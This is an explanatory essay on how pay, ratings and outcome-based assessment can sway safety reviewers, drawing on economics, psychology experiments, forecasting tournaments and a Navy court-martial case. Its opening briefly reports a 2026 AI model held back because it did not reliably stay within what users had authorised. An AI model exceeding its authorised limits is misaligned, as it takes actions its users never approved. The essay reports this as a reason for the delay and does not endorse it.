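# Independence of safety reviewers from commercial incentives and ratings by outcome

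## How a rating can reach a reviewer's decision

Many organisations employ *reviewers*, people who judge whether something such as a drug, a loan, an aircraft part or a new piece of software may go ahead, and who can refuse it or object to it. Banks have whole departments of reviewers, called the *control function*, made up of the risk, compliance and internal audit staff who check the business units. Almost everywhere, a refusal loses the reviewer's employer money, time or popularity, and the same employer sets the reviewer's pay and decides who is promoted and who keeps their job.

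A reviewer at an AI company may have to decide whether a new model can be released after the engineers have finished it and the sales staff have told buyers when to expect it. If the reviewer says no, the company goes without the revenue until the model is fixed, which may take months. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, since OpenAI wants a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle but also to stay within its limits. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the concerns came from the company's own researchers. Earlier that month, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic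 courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had described OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic as trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too risky.

A reviewer can err by approving something dangerous or non-compliant (a *false clearance*) or by refusing or delaying something safe (a *false block*). A false block costs the company sales right away. The harm from a false clearance comes later, if at all, and much of it may fall on people outside the company. An employer that looks only at its own accounts will therefore tend to think its reviewers block too much and to overlook false clearances.

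*Decisional independence* is the freedom to decide each case on its merits, without reward or penalty for which way the decision goes. A reviewer who has it may still have a boss, a salary review and a duty to explain bad work, as long as none of these depends on which way the reviewer decides. The usual threat to it is a *commercial incentive*, which is pay, equity, a rating or a promotion tied to the reviewed business selling more, shipping sooner or being worth more.

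### Routes from the employer to the decision

An employer can influence a reviewer's decision without ordering an approval, most plainly through pay. A reviewer whose bonus depends on sales, or who holds shares in the company as many employees of AI companies do, loses money by saying no if the refusal lowers sales or the share price. But a decision to wait may not lower the share price. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had sold shares to the public earlier that month, said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a matter of higher standards and said no particular incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic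 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quoted him as also writing of "costly delays" in launching models. So a company can lose revenue by waiting while its shareholders gain, at least for a morning. One opening price is thin evidence that investors liked the delay itself, and a chief executive who chooses to announce a pause is in a far more comfortable position than an employee who objects to a launch the chief executive wants. Still, a reviewer who holds shares has a financial reason to give whichever answer they expect the market to prefer, which is not always approval.

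Ratings and promotions affect a reviewer's decisions more slowly. Once a year, a manager whose own targets may include launch dates writes the reviewer's assessment. The manager can penalize refusals without mentioning them, by praising a colleague as pragmatic and describing the reviewer as hard to work with. Because a missed promotion lowers pay in every later year, a modest difference in ratings can be worth more to a reviewer than a large bonus, which affects only one year's income.

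The threat of removal or reassignment may change how a reviewer decides, but removing reviewers also changes who the reviewers are. Suppose a company moves its three strictest reviewers to other work and keeps the three most lenient. Its approval rate will rise even though no reviewer has changed how they judge, and the three who remain could truthfully tell an investigator that no one had pressured them.

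Extra scrutiny of refusals can also influence a reviewer. In many offices an approval needs only a signature, while a refusal needs a memorandum, a second opinion and a meeting with the head of the product. Each step may be sensible, but together they make refusal more work, and a tired, busy reviewer will feel the difference. One-sided checking also distorts the record of mistakes. If senior staff re-examine only refusals, the only errors they can find are mistaken refusals, and after a few years the reviewer's file will show only errors of excessive caution.

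All of these can influence a reviewer whether or not anyone intends them to. Deliberate pressure means that a manager uses pay, a rating, a transfer or a burden of paperwork to get a particular answer. Anticipation means that the reviewer predicts the personal consequences of an answer and adjusts it before anyone has spoken. A reviewer who has watched a colleague block two launches and then miss a promotion can adjust without being told to, and may be wrong about why the colleague missed it. The adjustment will probably be small, such as running one fewer test, reading a doubtful result favorably, or reducing an objection to a comment. It matters most in borderline cases, which are the ones a company needs a reviewer for.

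A rule against pressuring reviewers can catch deliberate pressure, which leaves emails and witnesses, but there is no such evidence when reviewers merely anticipate consequences. An employer can reduce that anticipation only by changing the consequences reviewers expect or by convincing them that their expectations are wrong. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* says that in November 2026 employees of the two companies told Axios they feared their leaders would put profits before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The employees were anonymous, and their fear does not prove that commercial interests changed any decision. But if reviewers share that fear, it can affect their work even if the spokesperson was sincere.

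### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard account of what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job and not another. They wanted to explain why many employment contracts specify a fixed wage, even where good measures of output exist, when economic theory recommended paying people for results. In their leading example, a school pays teachers by their pupils' scores in basic skills, and teachers may then neglect their pupils' curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed test answers to her pupils to raise her own performance rating.

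The model carries over to a reviewer with little change. Let the reviewer divide working time between speed and care. The employer can measure speed, more or less, by counting files closed on time. It cannot measure care. Pay follows the formula

S = αx + β

where S is total pay, x is measured speed, β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom add three assumptions. An hour of one task tires the worker exactly as much as an hour of the other. The worker is content to put in a certain number of hours without any bonus. And the unmeasured task is vital, so that the employer gets nothing of value if the worker neglects it completely, which is a fair description of a safety review that nobody carried out with care.

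In an invented example, a reviewer is content to work 40 hours a week for a salary of £1,500, and the employer adds £10 for each hour's worth of speed. The reviewer earns £1,650 by spending 25 hours on care and 15 on speed, or £1,900 by spending all 40 on speed. Giving up care therefore brings in another £250 for no extra effort, because the hours are equally tiring either way. Cutting the bonus to £1 reduces the gain to £25, but earning it still takes no extra effort. Any positive α, however small, therefore draws all the effort to speed, while a negative α, which fines speed, would make the reviewer abandon it entirely. With α at zero, the reviewer does not mind how the 40 hours are divided and is willing to divide them as the employer asks. Flat pay is therefore the best contract of this form, and Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even for a worker who does not mind risk.

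The all-or-nothing result comes from the assumption that hours are perfectly interchangeable. In the more general version of the model the best bonus for speed is proportional to

B_s − B_c × (C_sc / C_cc)

Here B_s and B_c are what the employer gains from a little more speed and a little more care. C_sc measures how much harder care becomes for the reviewer when speed increases, and C_cc measures how quickly care becomes harder as the reviewer does more of it. If speed and care compete for the same attention, C_sc is positive and the best bonus for speed is smaller. If care is also valuable enough, that bonus should be zero or negative. If speed and care help each other, as they might when tidy test records make a review both quicker and better, C_sc is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be if speed had no effect on how hard care is. Under this model, some deadlines can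 therefore be justified, depending on whether speed and care compete in the particular job.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer can encourage an activity by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. Where nobody can measure care, the employer can encourage it only by removing competing rewards, such as a bonus for speed. They also find that an employer should give the tasks it can measure well to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could follow this by paying a coordinator for punctual paperwork and giving the person who judges the model a flat salary.

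The model is about pay. Promotion is similar enough for the argument to extend to it, but removal and one-sided scrutiny of reviewers fit only by analogy. A more serious limit is that its argument for flat pay depends on the employer being harmed by careless work. If a bad release mainly harms strangers, a company may be satisfied with fast, careless reviews, and the argument no longer applies from the company's point of view. Someone else, perhaps a regulator or an insurer, would have to want careful reviews.

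### Twenty releases a year

An employer who cannot easily observe how careful a reviewer is may hope to infer it from results. *Outcome-based rating* judges a reviewer by what happened after the decisions, or by how many of them went one way. *Process-based rating* judges how the reviewer reached the decisions, by looking at the evidence sought, the reasoning and the adherence to method. An employer may learn little about a reviewer's care from results, even though results are what people want in the end. An example with invented numbers shows this.

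Suppose a reviewer handles 20 releases a year, 2% of releases are dangerous, and half of the dangerous releases that get through cause visible harm. A careful reviewer passes 5% of the dangerous releases and blocks 15% of the safe ones. A careless reviewer passes 20% of the dangerous releases and blocks 5% of the safe ones. Each release the careless reviewer handles has a 0.2% chance (0.02 × 0.20 × 0.5) of causing visible harm, so the chance of no visible harm from 200 releases over ten years is 0.998 to the power of 200, or about 67%. For the careful reviewer, that chance is about 90%.

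| Average over ten years (200 releases, 4 dangerous) | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous releases passed | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a record with no visible harm | about 90% | about 67% |
| Safe releases blocked | about 29 | about 10 |
| All releases blocked | about 33 | about 13 |
| Share of blocks that stopped something dangerous | about 11% | about 25% |

The careless reviewer lets through four times as many dangerous releases as the careful one, but more often than not will still finish the decade with a clean record. If the employer starts out thinking the two kinds of reviewer are equally likely, ten clean years should raise its estimate that the reviewer is careful from 50% to about 57%. The record would have to stay clean for about a hundred years to raise the odds to twenty to one in favor of careful. A record with visible harm is better evidence, but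 more than one in five reviewers with such a record would still be careful reviewers who had bad luck.

The careful reviewer makes about three false blocks a year and the careless reviewer makes one, so a manager who counts lost launches will notice the difference within two or three years. A rating by results therefore penalizes the careful reviewer for caution every year and is unlikely ever to penalize the careless one for carelessness. Rating reviewers by the share of their blocks that turned out to be right would make things worse, because the careless reviewer blocks only the most glaring cases and so scores higher.

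In a parallel case, the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in 2013. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how often these rates would identify a poorly performing surgeon. For colon cancer operations, the national death rate within 90 days was 3%, and the median surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years. With that many cases, a surgeon whose patients died at three times the national rate had about a 20% chance of being identified. A 90% chance would have required more than 200 operations. Thyroid and weight-loss operations kill fewer than one patient in a thousand, so a surgeon would probably not perform enough of them in a whole career for a death rate five times the average to show. Harrison and colleagues concluded that a normal death rate is not reliable evidence of acceptable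 performance. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a research review, includes a study of 2,724 physicians in 51 Illinois hospitals with a similar result. Measures of individual results had a median reliability of 0.1, on a scale where 1 would mean that differences in scores reflected only real differences between surgeons.

Surgeons at least see what happens to the patients they operate on, but a reviewer who blocks a release usually does not see what it would have done. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives two simple cases: a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how a candidate performs only after hiring them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where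 a judge who detains a defendant cannot learn whether the defendant would have come back for trial. In the invented example, 29 of the careful reviewer's 33 blocks were mistakes, but nobody at the company can tell which 29. The sales staff will suspect every block, and the reviewer can defend every one with no more proof than they have.

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate what would have happened in cases that reviewers refused. If similar cases go to both strict and lenient reviewers, the outcomes of those the lenient reviewers passed give an indication of what would have happened had the strict ones not refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea and warns that an exact answer requires overly strong assumptions. When the decision-maker knew things that the records omit, as an experienced reviewer often does, *Identification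 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range, not a single figure, for some measures of error. These methods also need many decisions, and a company with 20 releases a year, each different from the last, provides little data. The company may learn something by continuing to test a blocked model in-house, but this carries some risk. As the Anthropic spokesperson quoted by IBTimes UK put it, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

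Even a result that everyone can see is an uncertain guide to the quality of the decision behind it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that outcomes also depend on things outside the decider's control. According to the paper, judging a decision by its outcome is defensible only under strong assumptions, such as that the decider has suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Raters are also prone to *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse because of a result the decider could not have known.

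### The case for rating reviewers anyway

Employers have good reasons to hesitate before paying reviewers a flat salary, protecting them from removal and leaving them alone. Flat pay works in the multitask model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume a worker who is willing to do a fair amount of work unprompted and to divide it as instructed. Some reviewers are like that, but others, given a secure post and no assessment, will skim the test results, repeat last year's reasoning or go home early. Protection from removal covers these reviewers just as fully as it covers those who make an honest refusal.

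A diligent reviewer may also be wrong for years, because someone who never learns which judgements were mistaken has no way to improve them. Two reviewers with no common standard may reach opposite decisions on the same model, so that its release depends on who is on duty. Over ten years, the careful reviewer in the example stops 0.6 more dangerous releases than the careless one and blocks about 20 more safe ones, or roughly 33 additional false blocks for each additional dangerous release stopped. Whether that makes the careful reviewer better depends on how much harm a dangerous release could do. The additional false blocks are worth accepting if it could lead to mass casualties, but not if the worst it could do is embarrass the company for a week, because customers would then go without useful products for little benefit. A reviewer whom nobody rates makes that tradeoff privately, according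 to temperament.

Rating reviewers by visible harm alone also encourages them to refuse too much. A reviewer who blocks everything never makes a false clearance and so has a perfect safety record. An employer that punished harm severely and ignored refusals would get reviewers like this, and they would be no more independent than reviewers who feared for their bonuses.

The case for rating reviewers is sound, but it is hard to find something to rate them on. Harrison and colleagues suggested that hospitals measure common events instead of rare ones, check whether surgeons follow good practice, and judge rare deaths mainly at the level of the whole hospital. A company could similarly assess each reviewer by process and treat a disastrous release as evidence about the whole review system. However, a reviewer rated by process can learn to produce an impressive file without thinking very hard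 about what is in it.

Two methods measure accuracy more directly. A *back-check* is an independent repeat of a sample of a reviewer's work. If the sample includes approvals as well as blocks, it avoids the lopsided record that comes from re-examining blocks alone. A *known-answer test* is a planted case whose right answer is known to the tester but not to the reviewer. It solves both problems in the worked example, because the tester can plant as many dangerous cases as needed and knows the truth about a case even when the reviewer blocks it. Out of 40 planted dangerous releases, the careful reviewer would on average pass 2 and the careless one 8. At four dangerous releases a decade, ordinary work would take a century to supply that many cases. Out of 40 planted safe releases, the careful reviewer would wrongly block about 6 and the careless one about 2.

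The obstacle is making the planted cases, because the reviewer must take each one for ordinary work and the tester must be certain of the right answer. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* states that a set of agreed correct choices is often impractical to obtain, and no credible set could be produced for its own experiments. Building 40 dangerous models to test one reviewer would be impractical for an AI company. It could more easily alter a set of test results or add a worrying transcript to an otherwise clean file. This would test whether the reviewer reads the evidence closely, but not whether the reviewer would stand by a refusal just before a launch.

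## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

An employer who rates reviewers by results may mistake bad luck for bad judgement, and reviewers who expect this may start to make worse decisions. Experimenters have studied both problems, mostly with students and volunteers. They have good evidence that results affect how raters judge the decisions behind them. It is much less clear that rating people by results makes their decisions worse, and in the largest experiment people rated this way did slightly better.

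### One operation, two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student read this case twice, with several other cases in between. The operation succeeded in one version and killed the man in the other. Both times, the students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

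Students' ratings averaged 0.70 higher for the successful version across seven such pairs of stories. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%. They gave both versions the same rating in the rest, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether a result should count. Seven said no, even though they had rated successes higher, and one was unsure. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the results.

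A result is sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If a rater doesn't know what a physician knew, a patient's death is a reason to suspect that the physician overlooked something. Baron and Hershey accept this, so they told participants the odds and said that the decision-maker had no further information. They also ran a version with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where no further information existed. Forty people rated a man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, their ratings averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

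The same people also rated a man who took the certain $200 and then learned what the wheel would have given him. His average rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid. Similarly, if a reviewer blocks a product and a competitor then sells something like it without trouble, colleagues may well think less of the decision, even if it was reasonable on the evidence at the time.

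Results also affected whom people were willing to trust. In another of the experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other, the mystery deck, was unknown. In one version the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck has many red cards. The classmate who switched after losing had therefore chosen better than the one who switched after winning. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

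These were small groups of students at one university. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass story with 692 people recruited online, with the hypotheses and analysis registered in advance. Each person read only one ending, as a manager writing a review usually would. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. When the patient had made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The replication covers a single story, so it shows that the effect is real but not how large it would be elsewhere.

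Most of these participants, unlike the Pennsylvania students, said that a rater should take the result into account. They answered after giving their rating, so some may have been defending what they had just done. The 44 people who said the result should not count also rated the successful decision higher, by 0.64 standard deviations. With so few people, the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 1.1.

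Telling managers about outcome bias is therefore unlikely to remove it. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest going back over it from the point of view of the person who made it. Aiyer and colleagues mention a 2016 study in which Sezer and others reduced the bias by first drawing raters' attention to the decision-maker's intentions. An employer could also have someone grade a reviewer's file before anyone knows the result, so that the result can't influence the grade.

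### Basketball coaches after a one-point loss

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot give the same decision two different results, but they can compare basketball teams that won or lost by one point, since these teams played about equally well. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied what coaches in the NBA, the main North American professional league, did after such games. Price described the results in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. In data from over 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet the teams that lost by one point and those that won by one had nearly the same record over the five games before and the five games after.

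Coaches even reacted to their opponents' luck with free throws, the unopposed shots that a player takes after a foul. A coach can do almost nothing about how many of these go in, so they should not affect the choice of line-up. But when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was slightly more likely, by about half a percentage point, to change the line-up for the next game. According to BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again*, the economists estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

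Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump between narrow wins and narrow losses in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football. The jump had weakened over time.

The coaches were revising their own choices, whereas a manager rates someone else's. They may also have been protecting their jobs rather than reasoning badly. Price's article opens with the Phoenix Suns dismissing their coach three games into a season. A coach who expects that has good reason to be seen changing something after a loss, whether or not the change helps the team. It is hard to tell from the data whether a coach had this motive or misread a narrow loss. A safety reviewer could similarly be tempted to tighten the rules mainly to be seen doing so after an accident that no reasonable review would have prevented.

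### Answering for method or for results

Psychologists call it *process accountability* when people expect to explain how they reached a judgement, and *outcome accountability* when they expect to answer for how it turned out. Process-based and outcome-based ratings create these expectations at work. For a long time most experiments favored process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews this research, including an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) in which some participants expected an interview about how they had made their judgements, while others could earn a bonus for good answers. Those expecting the interview gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that the things they called 70% likely came closer to being true 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reasoned that outcome accountability adds stress and requires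 people to be right without giving them guidance on how.

The advantage of judging people by their method rather than their results seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people predicted a quantity from several clues. In elemental tasks, each clue adds or subtracts its own amount, much as floor area and distance from the station might each affect a rent. People who had to justify their method did consistently better at these than people judged by their results. They had no such advantage in configural tasks, where the clues interact, as when two medicines are harmless separately but dangerous together.

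De Langhe and colleagues' explanation is that having to justify a method helps people work out how much each clue counts, but doesn't help them judge a new case by comparing it with remembered ones. Patil and colleagues describe the result more strongly, saying that outcome accountability improved performance on configural tasks. De Langhe and colleagues' own summary claims only that the benefit of process accountability did not extend to those tasks. Safety review probably includes plenty of both kinds of judgement. Checking whether a test score exceeds a limit is simple, but whether a new ability is dangerous may depend on who can use it and which safeguards are in place.

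Patil and colleagues also doubt that the older experiments compared process and outcome accountability fairly. People in the process groups usually did not know what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to anticipate objections of every kind, whereas a reviewer in a company soon learns which parts of the form the manager reads. The process groups also tended to get an interview, which may have made them feel that their reasoning was valued, while several of the outcome groups got only a bonus. Some of the benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from vague standards and polite treatment, and an employer who replaced the interview with a checklist might lose that benefit.

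### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, add that most earlier experiments lasted a single session and used fairly stable tasks with answers the experimenters already knew. Their experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015, as part of a forecasting competition sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They recruited 1,850 people, nearly all with university degrees, and offered them 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and could update both until the question closed.

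The organizers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a question with two possible answers, the scorer writes 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the other, subtracts from each the probability that the forecaster gave it, squares the two differences and adds them together. A forecaster who gave 75% to something that happened scores

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 2, so lower is better.

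The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she scores 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, so she can expect 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she scores either 0 or 2 and can expect 0.60. If she hedges and says 50%, she gets 0.50 either way. In general, someone who believes the probability is q and reports p can expect a score of

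2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first part, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second part is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. Adding the distances without squaring them would encourage exaggeration, because the same forecaster would then expect a score of 0.84 for honestly reporting 70% and a better score, 0.60, for claiming to be certain.

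Chang and colleagues randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups. They rated the outcome group on accuracy alone. The process group got a monthly score for method. Half of that score came from counting activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the training all three groups had received. The hybrid group's rating gave equal weight to accuracy and method.

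| Basis of the rating | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | How often a written explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The process group had the least accurate averaged forecasts but wrote the most persuasive explanations. When readers changed a forecast after reading an explanation, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. Process accountability therefore spread useful knowledge more widely, although the advice itself was no better on average.

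The differences between individual forecasters were much smaller than the table may suggest. A typical member of the process group scored only 0.018 worse than a typical member of the outcome group, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the difference was not statistically reliable when Chang and colleagues measured plain distances. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group. The two kinds of accountability produced similar accuracy on early questions but differed more on later ones, a pattern that a one-session experiment would have missed. This fits the idea that people rated by accuracy gradually learned from their mistakes.

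In every group in the tournament, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate, yet the process group, which had the strongest reason to use them, did worst. Perhaps careful people both use good methods and forecast well, and rewarding people for appearing to use the methods does not make them careful. That would be the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, except that the reward would be for activity rather than speed. Chang and colleagues concede that they tried only one form of process accountability and that a better one might have done best.

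A further group had no accountability at all, and its averaged forecasts did worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a group rated on accuracy. This difference may not show that rating people improves their forecasts. Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups were not well matched, and the unrated forecasters also received no feedback, which may itself explain their worse score.

### Why safety reviewers are harder to score

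Forecasters in the tournament could answer more than a hundred questions, so good and bad luck could even out. Every scored question had a definite answer by the end, whatever anyone had predicted, and the organizers could compare people who had faced the same questions. Most safety reviewers decide far fewer cases, seldom see the harm they look for, and rarely learn whether they were right to block something.

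The Brier score would not solve this even if reviewers stated probabilities. Suppose that 2% of releases are dangerous and a reviewer reports 2% each time. Her expected score is 0.0392, where lower is better, while a colleague who never opens the file and always reports zero can expect 0.0400. The honest reviewer's advantage is less than 0.001, and luck would obscure the difference for many years. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, make a similar point about summer in Phoenix, Arizona, where a forecaster can nearly always be right by predicting no rain.

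A company could still score reviewers on smaller questions that come up often and settle quickly, such as how likely outside testers are to get past a particular safeguard within a month, or how likely customers are to report a certain kind of fault. With twenty such questions per release, the company would soon have enough answers to judge whether a reviewer's probabilities can be trusted on ordinary problems. It would have to assume that some of this skill carries over to disasters.

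### The argument over intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have a similar difficulty, because their analysts warn of events that may never happen, and their readers often want a particular answer. Tetlock and Mellers, who later took part in the tournament study, wrote about how to rate these analysts after a decade of recriminations over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They thought that American intelligence agencies were rating analysts mainly on their process. A 2007 directive listed eight standards for analysis, such as describing the quality of sources and separating evidence from assumption. Only the last was about making accurate judgements, and it included a caveat that accuracy could be hard to establish.

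The first argument for rating analysts by process is that rating them by results is unfair, since they cannot control events. If their careers depend on results, they may protect themselves by predicting whatever their colleagues predict, because an agency can hardly dismiss everyone at once. An analyst who has made a bad forecast may defend it as right in substance and wrong only on timing. Managers can inflate the scores by adding easy questions. Tetlock and Mellers compare this to the food company H. J. Heinz, where managers whose bonuses required profits to rise every year shifted the dates of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the company.

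Warnings are also hard to mark right or wrong, because people act on them. If an analyst predicts an attack and the government prevents it, the prediction looks mistaken. Tetlock and Mellers give the Y2K computer problem as a disputed example, since little went wrong after extensive preparation. An analyst can also defend an exaggerated warning as the right mistake, because missing a real threat would have been far worse. A safety reviewer who has blocked a harmless product can make the same argument, and will sometimes be correct.

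The argument against relying on process is that it can turn into box-ticking. Analysts may spend their effort on looking rigorous to their superiors instead of trying to understand the world, and peer reviewers who share a writer's outlook may approve work they ought to question. A rating for accuracy gives some protection to a dissenter whose colleagues call the work sloppy because they dislike its conclusion, since there is a record if the dissenter turns out to be right. This is a good reason to track results even when they come too late, or too seldom, to decide anyone's annual rating.

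Either kind of rating can also change which errors an analyst makes without reducing errors overall. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on slight evidence, another waits until the evidence is overwhelming, and the third is in between. The first will miss few weapons programs but accuse many innocent countries, and the second will do the reverse. If an agency punishes missed threats more severely, all three will probably raise more alarms, but none will be better at reading the evidence. The same applies to a company that punishes false clearances more severely after an accident. To reduce both kinds of error, it would have to give its reviewers better information, better training or more time.

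Tetlock and Mellers did not claim to know which system was better for analysts. They suggested trying mixtures of the two and running repeated competitions between methods. In the later tournament, members of the hybrid group forecast about as accurately as those rated on results alone and explained themselves more persuasively, which is encouraging for mixtures.

### Careers, bosses and rare disasters

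The experiments most resemble a reviewer's job in the thinking they require. The biggest difference is that the participants had little to lose. Students rated physicians they would never meet. The forecasters were volunteers who risked only a place in a ranking and could quit if they disliked the system. A reviewer who depends on the job for income may react much more strongly to a poor rating than they did.

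Nobody in the tournament had a boss who wanted a particular answer. The organizers did not stand to profit from events such as a North Korean missile launch, and the people who rated the written explanations were not competing with those who wrote them. Outcome accountability in the tournament meant rewarding people for being right. In a company, a manager who says that reviewers should answer for results may mean the number of products approved on time, and the tournament does not support judging reviewers by that measure. Tetlock and Mellers recognize this danger among analysts, who may tell politicians what they want to hear if they are judged on customer satisfaction. Even rating analysts on their process can create this pressure, because a supervisor who dislikes a conclusion can usually find fault with how the analyst reached it.

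Disasters are the hardest part of a safety reviewer's job to reproduce in an experiment. The tournament's questions closed within months, and there were enough of them for forecasters to learn from their errors. A reviewer watching for rare accidents cannot expect that kind of feedback. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts may become good at foreseeing rare events but less accurate on common ones. They advise managers to tell analysts how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid a single miss. No forecaster in the tournament worked under such an instruction, because the Brier score treats false alarms and misses alike.

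## Military judges and the fitness report

Unlike the forecasters in the tournament, a judge in the US armed forces may well answer to someone who wants a particular result. Military judges are officers and qualified lawyers who preside at courts-martial, the trials of service members. The Judge Advocate General, the senior lawyer of their service, assigns them to the bench and can later reassign them. The commander who orders a trial, the *convening authority*, often cares how it ends, because if a sailor deserts his ship for two months and keeps his rank, others in the crew may be more willing to desert.

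A judge's career also depends on the *fitness report*, which every naval officer receives at least once a year. In *United States v. Mitchell*, Larson (1993) explained that a superior grades the officer on qualities such as judgement and support for the organization, and ranks the officer against others of the same grade in the same organization. The Navy uses these reports to decide which officers to promote, which to keep and where to send them next, and competition is so close that slightly less enthusiastic wording can end a career.

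In military law, *unlawful command influence* is improper pressure on a court-martial from inside the hierarchy. A convicted defendant can raise it on appeal, which is how the Navy's rating of its judges came before the courts.

### A handwritten letter

On 22 June 1988 Captain Ron Garvin, the chief trial judge of the Navy and Marine Corps, sent a handwritten letter to Captain Bill Henderson, who led the three judges of the Transatlantic circuit. Garvin wrote Henderson's fitness reports, and Henderson rated other judges in the circuit. The Court of Military Appeals (1991) reprinted the letter in its decision in *United States v. Mabe*. Garvin wrote that defendants would choose Henderson's circuit over any other. In May, none of its judges had given anyone a bad-conduct discharge for unauthorized absence, and some petty officers had kept their rank after being convicted. Garvin had heard "grumblings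 from the Med" about sentences. He added that the circuit had by far the largest travel budget in the judiciary, which made it a prime target for savings.

Garvin gave no order and wrote that sentencing was entirely within Henderson's discretion. He said that he rarely commented on sentences for fear of chilling judges' independence, and that he had chosen an informal note because he wanted to help. But Henderson was unlikely to forget that Garvin would be grading him. On 6 July Garvin sent the Judge Advocate General a memorandum saying he was almost ready to recommend cutting one judge from the Mediterranean, which would leave the remaining judges with more work and less time for complaining.

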